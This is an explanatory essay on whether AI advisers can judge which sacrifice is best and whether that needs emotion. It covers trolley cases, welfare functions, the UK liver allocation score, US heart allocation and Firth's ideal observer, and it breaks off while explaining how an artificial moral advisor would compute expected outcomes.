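# Asking AI which sacrifice is best, and whether such judgements need emotion

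## What it means to ask an AI adviser which sacrifice is best

An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends a choice to a person or an institution, who then decides. When the choice is moral, philosophers and psychologists also call the system an "artificial moral advisor". Some of the choices people might bring to such a system are hard because somebody will lose out badly whatever happens, and the person or institution has to decide who.

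Suppose a health authority can afford to run only one of two clinics. The town clinic treats more people, but the valley clinic's patients are sicker on average and live a long way from any other doctor. The authority gives an AI system the records of both clinics and asks which one to close.

Whichever clinic closes, its patients bear a sacrifice, meaning a serious loss that some people suffer or accept so that others gain or escape harm. The authority asking for the best choice wants a socially optimal trade-off, which is the option that ranks highest under a stated rule for combining everyone's gains and losses (economists call such a rule a social welfare function). One person may distrust the system's answer because they suspect it has bad data or the wrong rule. Another may believe that nothing without feelings could judge a sacrifice well, however good its data, because doing so takes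 felt concern for the people who lose. Evidence that settles one doubt may not settle the other.

### Who bears the loss, and how it comes about

A soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to shield his comrades accepts his own death. If somebody else shoves him onto it, the outcome is the same, but the loss is imposed on him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* entry reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's further point that the person who shoves intends the harm to the soldier as a means of saving the others. Closing a clinic also imposes a loss. The valley's residents might conceivably offer to give up their clinic, which would make the authority's decision much easier to defend, but an AI system's recommendation cannot take the place of that offer.

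Philosophers usually use two versions of the trolley problem to show how imposed losses differ. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot escape. In the switch case, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push someone off a bridge into its path. Both acts kill one person and save five, but many people think it is permissible to turn the switch and wrong to push. Psychologists use the term "sacrificial dilemmas" for cases like these, in which harming one person would save several.

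The doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas, offers an explanation. It holds that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good can be permissible, even where causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. The death on the side track is a side effect, since the five would be just as safe if that track were empty, whereas the man on the bridge saves them by blocking the trolley. Even then, the good must be large enough to justify the side effect, and plausible versions of the doctrine also require people to look for a less harmful way of achieving it. A doctor could not justify treating kidney stone pain with a lethal dose of morphine by saying that she foresaw the death but did not intend it.

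The distinction is less secure than it seems from the two cases. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose papers made the cases famous, later changed her mind and argued that a bystander should not turn the switch. People may also be unable to tell means from side effects until they have decided what is right. Joshua Knobe's experiments indicate that we are more likely to call a result intentional when we disapprove of it. Suppose someone steers the trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Anyone who says that this person intended the workman's death, but that the bystander who saves five only foresaw one, has probably based the description on a moral judgement.

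Warren Quinn's version of the doctrine works better for cases like the clinics. Quinn asks whether a plan works by involving the people it harms. He does not forbid such plans outright, but holds that they need a larger benefit to justify them. The authority's plan works by moving money from one building to another, and it would work just as well if every patient in the valley found a good doctor next door. So the clinic decision is much closer to the switch than to the footbridge, as most budget decisions probably are. An AI system's answer about pushing a man off a bridge is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle budget decisions. The clinic decision also differs from both trolley cases because the health authority already owes care to the patients of both clinics, whereas the bystander has no special duty to anyone on the tracks.

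### Utilitarian and deontological judgement

An adviser gives utilitarian advice when it recommends whatever produces the most good overall, and deontological advice when it recommends respecting a duty or a right even if doing so leads to a worse outcome. Experimenters often apply these labels to single answers. According to the description of earlier research in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025), the characteristic utilitarian answer in the footbridge case is that five lives matter more than one, and the characteristic deontological answer is that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences.

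The two sorts of adviser may well agree about the clinics. They would disagree if the authority had promised the valley its clinic for another ten years. A utilitarian would count the broken promise only through its effects, such as lost trust. A deontologist would treat the promise as a reason in its own right, though not necessarily a decisive one, since many deontologists accept that a duty is overridden when keeping it would be catastrophic.

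So a single "utilitarian" answer reveals little about the outlook behind it. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) discuss several studies in which people with psychopathic traits were more willing than others to sacrifice one person to save many. This is awkward because utilitarians are supposed to care about everyone's good, while psychopaths are notorious for caring about their own. The researchers explain the finding by separating two ways in which utilitarianism departs from ordinary morality. Utilitarians accept *instrumental harm*, which means harming innocent people when the greater good requires it, and *impartial beneficence*, which means giving everyone's welfare equal weight, with no extra for oneself, one's family or one's compatriots. Trolley cases test acceptance of instrumental harm but hardly measure impartial beneficence.

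To measure the two separately, the group drew up 94 statements, had 11 moral philosophers of different schools criticise them, and presented the remaining 77 to 960 people online. They then cut the list to nine. Five statements concern impartial beneficence, including the claims that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it and that one must give up one's own leg if nothing else will save a stranger's life. The four on instrumental harm cover cases such as torturing an innocent person to prevent a bombing and accepting innocent deaths as collateral damage. The division roughly matches the one between losses people volunteer to bear and losses they impose on others.

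Among ordinary people, the two attitudes were almost unrelated. The correlation (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) was .04 in the first sample and .14 in a second sample of 282. Among 81 moral philosophers, more than half of them graduate students, it was .75. Kahane and colleagues recruited from some institutes that lean towards utilitarianism and others that lean against it, which probably raised the philosophers' figure, but the gap is very large. Philosophical theory seems to link two attitudes that are mostly unrelated in other people. Thoroughgoing utilitarians are also rare among the public. Only about one in twenty people scored 5 or more, on a scale from 1 to 7, across the nine statements.

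Later work mostly supports the division. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* (Ambrasė, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2025) found that two factors fitted the answers of 378 Germans well. However, an earlier German translation had failed to reproduce this pattern, and translations into some other languages have produced a different one. The relationship between the trolley cases and impartial beneficence is less certain. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a paper on how to model answers to moral dilemmas, reports that the research showed no reliable association. Yet in the sample of 282, people who scored higher on impartial beneficence were somewhat more willing to endorse the sacrifice, which the researchers found puzzling.

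Both attitudes matter to the decision about the clinics. The authority has to decide whether a patient in the valley counts for exactly as much as a patient in the town, and then whether it may let one group lose out for the sake of the other. If an AI system recommends pushing the man off the footbridge, that is some evidence of how it would answer the second question, but it could still give more weight to the townspeople when answering the first.

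### Knowing what someone feels, and feeling it

"Emotion" covers any felt response, including fear, anger, pity and guilt. People use "empathy" both for knowing what somebody feels and for feeling it with them. Knowing what somebody feels is called cognitive empathy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* entry, the term often covers any way of gaining that knowledge, so someone who infers sadness from a diagnosis of depression has exercised cognitive empathy. Affective empathy is sharing the feeling while being aware that it belongs to the other person. Without that awareness it is contagion, as when panic spreads through a crowd.

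Neither of these is the same as caring. Suppose an official at the health authority reads a letter from a man in the valley who dreads a two-hour bus journey to each treatment. She may work out that he is frightened, or feel some of the fear herself. She may feel sorry for him and want to help, which psychologists call sympathy or empathic concern. This reaction is the closest to what "felt concern" means in arguments about AI advisers. Or the letter may just upset her, so she puts it at the bottom of the pile. Psychologists call this personal distress, and it is about her own discomfort.

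These responses often occur together, but each can occur without the other. Sharing someone's pain can overwhelm a person so much that she has no attention left for the sufferer. A detached recognition that somebody is in need may be enough to produce sympathy without any shared feeling. According to *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, the cognitive and affective forms of empathy also rely on partly distinct brain networks, and damage or treatment can affect one without the other.

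If an AI system has any of these capacities, it is most likely to have cognitive empathy, because the broad definition requires only a correct inference. An imaginative grasp of a loss is a stronger notion, which requires representing to oneself what the loss is like for the person who bears it. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could do that without feeling something.

### Four claims that "emotion is needed" can make

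The objection that an AI adviser lacks emotion could mean at least four things, and they have different consequences for the health authority.

The claim that such judgements need emotion could be about what a moral judgement *is*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* entry, the thought that a neighbour did wrong might resemble an ordinary factual belief, such as one about astronomy, or the urge to thump a computer that will not work. Some sentimentalists (philosophers who give feelings a central place in morality) hold that emotions or similar attitudes make up the judgement itself. *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement* (Eggers, 2022) sets out an argument for this view, which is that people cannot make moral judgements without emotions and emotions are enough to make one, so moral judgements must consist of emotions. Eggers replies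 that the available evidence fits equally well with the rationalist view that moral judgements are beliefs. Even if the sentimentalists are right, the authority has little reason to worry, because a system without feelings could still pick out the right clinic, though strictly speaking it would not be making a moral judgement.

A more threatening claim is that emotion is how we learn what is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view of this kind, epistemic sentimentalism, which holds that suitable emotional responses are central to justifying or understanding moral verdicts. If so, an adviser without feelings might record the longer bus journeys but fail to see how much they matter, and so give worse advice. A defender of the adviser can answer that it may learn the same things from what patients and nurses say about their experience. Experiments can do more to test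 this claim than the other three, because it predicts mistakes.

Emotion might also restrain people from doing harm. People who regret causing harm will presumably try to cause less of it, and the doctrine of double effect gives that effort an important place. Michael Walzer argues that those who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to keep the harm small. In the study by Kahane and colleagues, people with more empathic concern were less accepting of instrumental harm, which adds a little psychological support. However, the argument depends on the restraint rather than the emotion, and the authority could secure some restraint by instructing the system to search for milder options, such as opening the valley clinic two days a week, before it recommends any closure. Restraint is also not always good, because an official who cannot bear to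 close either clinic may end up running both badly.

The last claim is that feeling is *owed* to the people who lose. If the authority rightly closes the valley clinic on the system's advice and sends every patient the same form letter, many would say the patients still have a complaint, because nobody has regretted their loss or even attended to it. Philosophers use the term "moral remainder" for what is still owed or regretted after a justified choice has harmed someone. More accurate advice would not answer this complaint. But the authority seems to be the one that owes the patients this feeling, so the complaint rules out an AI adviser only if using one makes officials less likely to regret the patients' loss or attend to it.

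A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. Critics who say AI systems cannot advise on sacrifices because they lack feelings therefore need to say which claim they mean.

### What would make the advice reliable

"Reliable" is just as ambiguous. In its plainest sense, it means accurate about the facts, such as how many patients in the valley would miss treatment if their clinic closed, or how much longer people in the town would wait if they lost theirs. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes software that would make such forecasts and rank the options by the user's own values, and it mentions public-health emergencies as one use. Forecasts have the advantage that they can be checked against what happens, but if the authority closes the valley clinic, it cannot find out what would have happened had it closed the town's.

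Even with perfect forecasts, someone has to decide how many longer waits in the town are as bad as one missed treatment in the valley. Giubilini and Savulescu leave these weights to the user, so the advice is conditional: if these are your principles, then this is what you ought to do. That works well enough for a person choosing an ethical restaurant, but a health authority acts for thousands of people who do not share one set of principles. Myers and Everett call the choice of ethical framework a fundamental challenge for anyone who builds these systems. The adviser's weights need to be defensible, which is a lower standard than being correct. The authority must be able to state them in public and justify them to the patients who lose.

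Consistency is easier to check. The recommendation should stay the same when the authority asks which clinic to keep instead of which to close, or lists the valley before the town. If a change of wording alone changes the answer, the answer depends on something other than the facts and the weights. Passing the test shows much less than failing it, because a system that always closed the smaller clinic would pass every time.

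The remaining sense concerns confidence. A well-calibrated forecaster who is 70 per cent sure of each of a hundred predictions gets about seventy of them right. Later events can't test a judgement about weights in that way, but an adviser's confidence can still match the difficulty of the case. It should be high when every defensible set of weights leads to the same choice of clinic, and low when a small change in the weights would reverse the ranking. Suppose the system was 95 per cent confident in closing the valley clinic, but would have chosen to close the town's if it had given slightly more weight to the sickest patients. Its advice would be unreliable in this sense even if all its forecasts came true.

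## When a trade-off counts as socially optimal

Neither closure is socially optimal until the health authority has chosen one of several social welfare functions. Economists begin with Pareto improvements, which are changes that leave at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Hardly anyone objects to such changes, but they can't settle which clinic to close, because any change that imposes a sacrifice leaves someone worse off.

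### Three rules and three winners

Suppose three people would have the following levels of welfare under options A, B and C, measured on the same scale for each person.

| Option | Welfare of the three people | Sum | Sum of square roots | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 9, 1) | 19 | 7.00 | 1 |
| B | (7, 7, 4) | 18 | 7.29 | 4 |
| C | (5, 5, 5) | 15 | 6.71 | 5 |

No move from one of these options to another is a Pareto improvement. The last three columns correspond to three standard welfare functions. If u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ are the welfare levels of n people, and W is the score of the option, the functions are:

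- utilitarian: W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
- prioritarian: W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ), where g rises with welfare, but more and more slowly
- maximin: W = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

A utilitarian chooses A because it has the largest sum, even though the third person has almost nothing. A prioritarian gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. With the square root as a convenient choice of g, raising someone from 1 to 4 adds one point to the score, and so does raising someone from 4 to 9, which takes five units instead of three. A prioritarian using this g chooses B. Maximin ranks options by how the worst-off person fares, so C ranks first.

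Maximin favours C over B, although C gives the first two people two units less each and the third person only one unit more. It would still favour C if the first two had 700 each under B instead of 7. John Rawls, the philosopher most often associated with maximin, meant it for the basic institutions of a society, not for single decisions about clinics or organs. The prioritarian answer depends on the choice of g. If g raises welfare to the power 0.7, B still comes first, but at 0.8 A does. Few people have moral intuitions precise enough to choose between those two exponents, so an AI adviser that was very confident in B would be badly calibrated, even if it had measured everybody's welfare perfectly.

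A Pareto improvement on B, such as (7, 7, 5), would beat B under all three rules. This is a good reason to look for milder options before arguing about which rule is right.

### Compensation that nobody pays

Some economists wanted to judge changes without comparing one person's welfare with another's. In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test that a change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Much of modern cost-benefit analysis is based on this test.

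In the move from B to A, the first two people gain 2 units each and the third loses 3. If units can be transferred without waste, each winner could give the third person 1.5, leaving the three with (7.5, 7.5, 4), which is a Pareto improvement on B. A therefore passes the test, even if the winners never compensate the loser. Under A itself, no such transfer takes place, and the third person has only 1 unit.

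The outcome that everyone could accept is (7.5, 7.5, 4), which is a different option from A. If the authority can arrange the transfer, it should compare that option with B. If it can't, the fact that the winners could have compensated the third person does very little to justify that person's loss. When units can be transferred freely, the test also favours whichever option has the larger total, as utilitarianism does.

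People mostly cannot transfer health to each other. The town's patients could pay for a minibus from the valley, but someone with a new liver cannot give two of the extra years to the next person in line. Analysts usually deal with this by valuing benefits at what people would pay for them, which favours the rich, who can pay more for the same benefit.

### Years of healthy life as a unit

The numbers in the example were given, but a real health authority has to measure health benefits. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. They multiply each year of life by a weight for the person's state of health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Ten years at a weight of 0.6 make 6 QALYs. A treatment that raised the weight to 0.9 for those ten years would add 3 QALYs, the same as a treatment that gave someone else three more years in full health.

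The QALY is only a unit, and an authority can combine QALYs in different ways. If it adds them up and funds whatever produces the most, it is using a utilitarian function with health in place of welfare. It could instead give extra weight to people who have had few healthy years so far. Many people dislike two consequences of the plain sum. Saving somebody with a lasting disability adds fewer QALYs than saving somebody without one, and saving a young person with decades ahead usually adds more than saving an old person. Whether the second consequence is a fault is disputed in the debate over how the United Kingdom allocates livers for transplant.

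### How the UK decides who is offered a liver

NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, counted 781 people on the liver transplant list in its report on the ten years to March 2025. Since March 2018, it has used the National Liver Offering Scheme to offer livers from donors who died after a brain injury. Most of these livers go to non-emergency adult patients. The scheme ranks these patients by a Transplant Benefit Score. Two statistical models produce this score, not a language model like those researchers now test by asking them to choose between patients.

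The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes the three aims that the designers considered. Need puts the sickest patients first, utility those who would live longest after a transplant, and benefit those who would gain the most extra life from one. The charity notes that these aims "would each pick a different person". *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that most countries have relied on urgency, a form of need. Similarly, under the UK's previous arrangement, the local transplant centre had the first offer of a liver and usually gave it to its sickest suitable patient.

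Statisticians compared the aims by rerunning the 2013 allocations, which involved 1,287 registrations and 629 donors. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation to transplant staff, gives the results.

| Rule | Patients who died waiting or became too ill | Patient-years of life |
|---|---|---|
| Existing practice | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
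| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

It would be natural to expect the utility rule to get the most life out of the livers, but it came well behind need and benefit. The reason is that the count starts when a patient joins the list. As *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* explains, the UK judges a national scheme by survival from registration, not from the operation. Patients who would do best after a transplant are often well enough to wait, and the utility rule leaves sicker people to die while they do. Had the designers counted only the years after transplant, the utility rule would probably have looked much better. Benefit beat need by only 75 patient-years, or about 1.4 per cent, with the same number of deaths. (The simulated need rule also required a better than even chance of living five years after the transplant, so it was not a pure sickest-first rule.)

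The score itself works as follows. One model uses a patient's age, diagnosis and blood tests to predict the chance of still being alive at each point over the next five years without a transplant. A second predicts the same chances if the patient receives the particular liver on offer. Each set of chances forms a curve, and the area under the curve is the time the patient can expect to live within those five years. The score is the area between the two curves:

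TBS = ∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₀(t) dt

Here S₁(t) is the predicted chance of being alive t years from now with this liver, and S₀(t) is the chance without it. The liver goes first to the patient with the highest score, and the order can change with the next liver because the second model uses the donor's characteristics. At launch the score used 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force from 3 October 2025, lists 16 and six. It also gives the score to five decimal places, which is far more precise than any forecast of how long a sick person will live.

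The score is one of several rules for allocating livers, and it does not apply to every liver. Patients whose livers have suddenly failed, along with several smaller groups, come before everyone else. When a liver reaches the non-urgent adults, a random draw sends it, one time in ten, to people with less common liver conditions, and it goes to whoever among them has waited longest. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped go to a nearby transplant centre, whose doctors choose the recipient.

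Mortality on the waiting list did fall significantly at first. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, compared registry data from before the scheme with data from its first two years. They also found that people lived longer after joining the list and that survival after transplant did not get worse. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the score from that of offering livers nationally, which began at the same time.

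Later figures are less encouraging. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, groups patients by the year they joined the list. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of each group died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Since then the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, so at least one group has fared no better than those before it. The share who received a transplant within a year has also varied, from 59 to 74 per cent.

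### What a five-year horizon leaves out

This score caps each patient's gain at five years. The following invented figures show how much that cap can matter.

| Expected years of life | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Within five years, without a transplant | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Within five years, with a transplant | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Gain within five years (the score) | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Whole remaining life, without a transplant | 4 | 2 |
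| Whole remaining life, with a transplant | 35 | 13 |
| Gain over the whole remaining life | 31 | 11 |

The older patient gets the liver by a clear margin, although the younger one would gain almost three times as many years from it. Both forecasts could be accurate. The result comes from the time horizon, which is as much a part of the welfare function as the choice between a sum and a minimum.

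Seven patient organisations made this complaint in April 2025. Their joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), explains that the designers chose five years because they lacked longer-term data, and argues that the cap underestimates what younger people gain. It quotes a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, which found that the formula predicted more benefit for older patients, including some not ill enough to qualify for the list, than for many younger patients with very severe disease. The study does not show how many younger patients died because of the formula.

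Younger patients can lose out even without the cap. In the invented case, the 65-year-old would also come first under a pure need rule, with 1.5 expected years against 3.0. A score that dropped the cap but still used age to predict death could rank many young people low on need. A longer horizon would also make the forecasts less certain and push older patients down the list, perhaps further than the public would accept.

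The charities also complained that the score counts survival but not quality of life. One patient, who waited more than three years, told them, "I wasn't living; I was existing." The score counts those years the same as years of good health. Using QALYs would change this, though the charities acknowledge that comparing quality of life across different liver diseases is hard.

They also asked for an explanation of how much each factor counts. The request is reasonable, because the data alone do not determine the weights. In May 2023, after discussion in two committees, NHS Blood and Transplant set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, even though the factor was statistically significant.

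The organisation had promised nothing by then, but a formal review followed, and PSC Support announced that webinars on the review's draft recommendations would be held on 23 September 2025. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties. PSC Support's *NLOS*, its response to the draft six days later, describes a large change. The proposed score would measure need, including quality of life and other clinical factors as well as the risk of death. It would not use age as an unadjusted variable. The calculation would be simpler, with a tool for working out a score, and patients would have an appeals process.

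In his bulletin for December 2025 and January 2026, the medical director for transplantation reported that the committee had finished its review and that the work, led by Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford, would move to implementation (Manas, 2025, *Medical Director Bulletin*). The change may take a while. PSC Support complained that adjustments to the existing scheme had gone unimplemented for more than five years after approval.

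The simulation suggests that the UK would give up few years of life by moving from benefit to need, at least within the time horizon and population that the designers modelled. It may also gain a rule that patients can understand and challenge. Neither advantage shows that need is the correct aim, but officials' ability to explain a rule to the people who lose out under it is a benefit that the total number of years does not capture.

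### A better forecast for hearts

The United States ranks candidates for a heart mainly by medical urgency, and the debate has been over how to measure it. The current system sorts adults into six levels, largely by the treatments they are receiving. Lyden, White and Parker, in *Exploring a New Framework for US Heart Allocation*, report the criticism that this system is open to gaming and separates high-risk from low-risk patients poorly. Their alternative, the US Candidate Risk Score, estimates how likely a candidate is to die or become too ill for surgery within six weeks without a transplant.

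Lyden's team published a study of the latest version in JAMA in October 2026 (HealthDay, 2026). The model uses five laboratory measurements and four kinds of device that support the heart. The researchers tested it on candidates who were waiting on the same date, and so competing for the same hearts. On a common measure of how well a score separates those who die from those who do not, the new score averaged 0.807 and the six levels averaged 0.693. A value of 0.5 on this measure is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

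They then re-ranked the candidates for 45,530 donor hearts. Under the new system, 67 per cent of the people who had received a heart would have been lower on the list. The six-week death rate of first-ranked candidates rose from 11.2 to 15.7 per cent. This was the intended result, because it means the people at the top were closer to dying without a transplant. A national ranking by the score would have raised the figure to 23.0 per cent, according to UA.News' *US develops more accurate index for allocating donor hearts*, which summarises another outlet's report.

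A candidate who moves down the list may still get the heart, since a centre may turn down an offer for the person in first place. UA.News also notes that the study did not establish how many deaths the new ranking would prevent or how recipients would fare afterwards. How they fare matters because the sickest candidates may gain fewer years from a heart. Researchers who studied children's heart transplants, quoted in Contemporary Pediatrics (2026), argue that allocation should no longer depend only on deaths on the waiting list and should also take account of outcomes after transplant. A more accurate forecast of need cannot settle this choice between need and benefit.

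The forecast also doesn't seem to require very advanced AI. William Parker, the senior researcher on the 2024 version of the score, explained in Newswise's *Updating allocation algorithms could help donor hearts reach the transplant patients* that he had expected deep learning to be much more accurate, but a fairly standard regression did well. For decisions like this one, an AI adviser may improve the predictions less than people suppose.

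### Whether one person's gain can cancel another's loss

The designers of the liver scheme added up patient-years across everyone on the list, so a year gained by one patient offset a year lost by another. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls objected to combining different people's gains and losses in this way. A woman can sensibly accept a painful operation now for ten healthy years later, because she will enjoy those years herself. Utilitarians, he argued, extend this reasoning from one life to a whole society. But no one person experiences all of a society's gains and losses. In option A, the third person has 1 unit, and the 9 units that each of the other two has do not compensate him, so a larger total is not enough to justify his loss. Philosophers call this objection the separateness of persons.

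Robert Nozick drew a stronger conclusion in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that rights are constraints, or limits on what anyone may do to a person, whatever good would come of it. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting his organs. Killing the visitor would increase both the sum and the sum of square roots. Maximin doesn't rule it out either, because the worst-off person ends up dead either way. None of the three functions can capture what is wrong with the killing, because they depend only on how people fare at the end, not on who did what to them. An adviser that respects rights therefore has to remove forbidden options before it ranks the rest.

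This version of the objection doesn't apply to most decisions about scarce care. Nobody on the waiting list has a prior right to a particular dead donor's liver, so giving it to one patient takes nothing from the person who comes second. The objection would apply to the clinics if the valley's patients had a right to theirs, for instance because of a promise.

The objection to adding also applies to rules that give priority to the worse off. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), imagines a man trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Most people think we should rescue him however many viewers there are, but if we add up their disappointment, some number of viewers must outweigh his pain. Giving priority to the worse off only raises that number. Under the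 square-root rule, dropping one person from 4 to 1 is worth it once 54 people at 7 each gain a tenth of a unit, compared with 31 people under the plain sum.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, reply that taking each person seriously requires adding up the deaths. If deaths do not add up, NHS Blood and Transplant had no reason to prefer a rule with 48 deaths to one with 93. Each of the additional 45 people has a separate life to lose, and refusing to count them treats their deaths as irrelevant. John Taurek accepted something close to this in 1977, when he argued that he might toss a coin to decide between saving one stranger and saving five. Most critics of utilitarianism reject that conclusion.

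The consequentialist can also appeal to what people would agree to in advance. Before anyone knows who will fall ill, a rule with fewer deaths gives everyone a better chance, so it can be justified even to those who later lose out. This argument works well for people who have no idea whether they will ever need a liver, but badly for a 27-year-old who is already on the list and knows that his age lowers his score. We could ask what he would have chosen before he knew his diagnosis, but Rawls thought that people in such ignorance would protect the worst-off position instead of gambling on the best average.

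In the surgeon case, consequentialists point out that people would soon stop visiting a hospital known to kill visitors, so a strict ban does more good than deciding case by case. They also ask why anyone who cares about rights should refuse to violate one right to prevent five violations. Defenders of constraints reply that rights limit what each of us may do to a person, and do not require us to minimize the total number of violations. This seems to explain better why the visitor may complain. The consequentialist account implies that the case against killing him is weaker if the surgeon can keep it secret, which is hard to believe.

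The reply is strong when the losses are alike but weak when they are very different. Some philosophers therefore add up claims only if they are comparable in seriousness to the gravest claim on the other side. Years of life can then be weighed against years of life, which permits something like the liver scheme, but missed goals cannot be weighed against electric shocks. It is hard to say where "comparable" ends, because a long series of small steps leads from death down to a mild headache. For the clinics, the view would mean that enough missed cancer treatments in the town could outweigh missed treatments in the valley, but slightly longer waits for a routine appointment could not, however many townspeople faced them.

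## The case for an adviser without feelings

Suppose the health authority has agreed on a welfare function and ruled out every option that would violate anyone's rights. It still has to work out which closure ranks first, and its officials may do that badly because one has just read a frightening letter from the valley and another takes her own children to the town clinic. A system without feelings would have neither problem. The argument for consulting one has three premises and a conclusion.

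1. Which option is best depends on the facts, on forecasts of what each option would lead to, and on weighing the gains and losses consistently.
2. People's emotions distort all three in known ways.
3. A machine can gather facts, make forecasts and weigh outcomes better than people can, and without those distortions.
4. So a machine's recommendation deserves weight when people choose.

The conclusion is only that the authority should count the recommendation as evidence, as it would a surveyor's report. It may still decide the other way. Even this conclusion follows only if the first premise lists everything that matters. If the best choice also depends on giving each consideration the right weight, a machine could be perfectly consistent and still use the wrong weights.

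To support the second premise, Giubilini and Savulescu point to outbreaks of bubonic plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s. These led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, although they made more people ill and killed more. Giubilini and Savulescu attribute this to people reacting more strongly to rare disasters than to frequent small losses. The comparison is not entirely fair, since mosquitoes spread malaria and a military quarantine would do little to stop them. Giubilini and Savulescu also cite evidence that fearing an outcome makes people think it more likely.

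When fear makes someone overestimate a probability, the mistake is factual, and anyone can check it by counting. It is harder to say what mistake an official makes when pity leads her to give the valley's patients extra weight. A prioritarian might think her weights are about right. To call her pity a distortion, we would need to know the undistorted weights, and the premise doesn't include them.

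### Firth's ideal observer

Philosophers were interested in judges without these weaknesses long before anyone proposed building one. According to ideal observer theories, the truth of a moral judgement depends on the attitudes of a hypothetical observer. As Kawall (2013), in *Ideal Observer Theories*, explains, these theories give the observer traits that would remove the common flaws in human reactions. The philosopher Roderick Firth (1951), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, proposed the best-known version. On his account, to say that closing the valley clinic is right is to say that an ideal observer would react to the closure in a certain way. The observer has six properties:

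- It is *omniscient* about non-ethical facts, from every patient's diagnosis to every bus timetable. Firth could not limit it to the morally relevant facts, because a test of relevance would assume part of what the theory has to explain.
- It is *omnipercipient*, which means that it can visualise, imagine and use all of this information at once.
- It is *disinterested*, so it doesn't favour the town because its cousin lives there.
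- It is *dispassionate*, so emotions do not sway it, and that includes love and compassion.
- It is *consistent*, and reacts in the same way to cases that are alike.
- In all other respects it is *normal*, like an average human being.

Omnipercipience differs from omniscience because it requires vividly picturing the facts as well as knowing them. An official can know that 140 valley patients would face a two-hour bus journey, and repeat the number to the board, without picturing any of those journeys. Even if she were omniscient and knew every fact about the journeys, she might still not picture them. An omnipercipient observer would vividly picture all 140, with details such as the six o'clock start, the man who is sick on the way home and the daughter who loses a day's pay to go with him. It would do the same for everyone in the town who would wait longer, and keep both groups in mind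 at once.

The requirement makes sense because people tend to react to what they picture rather than to everything they know. One letter from the valley can move an official more than a table of waiting times for 3,000 people in the town. Omnipercipience corrects this by making the observer picture the 3,000 as clearly as the man who wrote, rather than by making her ignore his letter. A computer that processes every patient's record at once has part of this power, but processing a description of a journey isn't obviously the same as imagining the journey.

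Firth considered giving his observer love and compassion and decided against it. *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (Campbell, 2018) quotes a passage in which Firth denies that a man is "necessarily a better moral judge" for having such virtues. He thought they were valuable in a judge because of the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them, and an observer can have those two qualities without the virtues. This is probably the best philosophical support for an adviser without feelings.

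It supports a slightly different conclusion, though, because Firth's observer is an otherwise normal human being, not a machine, and it has to react. The philosopher Richard Brandt took the reaction to be something like a feeling of approval. If he was right, an observer that registered every fact about both closures but felt nothing about either would give no verdict. Campbell's own observer, unlike Firth's, is benevolent. It cares impartially about the welfare of all conscious creatures and values that welfare for its own sake, which would at least explain why it minds which clinic closes.

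### How the artificial moral advisor would work

Critics have objected that no human could be an ideal observer. In response, Giubilini and Savulescu propose software that would come closer to being one than we do.

The user supplies the values. An official could enter her principles directly, or choose a version prepared by a Catholic or utilitarian expert. She could also answer questions about what she would think right in various situations, from which the software would infer her rules. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, list other methods, such as observing the user's choices, comparing them with other people's, and learning from her feedback on recommendations. They describe some of these as quite futuristic, which seems less true now that anyone can discuss their values with a language model.

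The system then collects the facts that those values make relevant, models the options and forecasts the outcome of each. It can calculate an option's expected utility by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that only the number of treatments patients miss matters. If the valley clinic closes, there is a 70 per cent chance that the bus service survives and patients miss 40 treatments, and a 30 per cent chance that it doesn't and they miss 200. The expected number of missed treatments is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 200 = 88. If closing the town clinic would certainly lead to 80 missed treatments, the system recommends closing that one. An optimistic official who put the risk to the buses at 20 per cent would get 72 for the valley clinic and recommend closing it instead.

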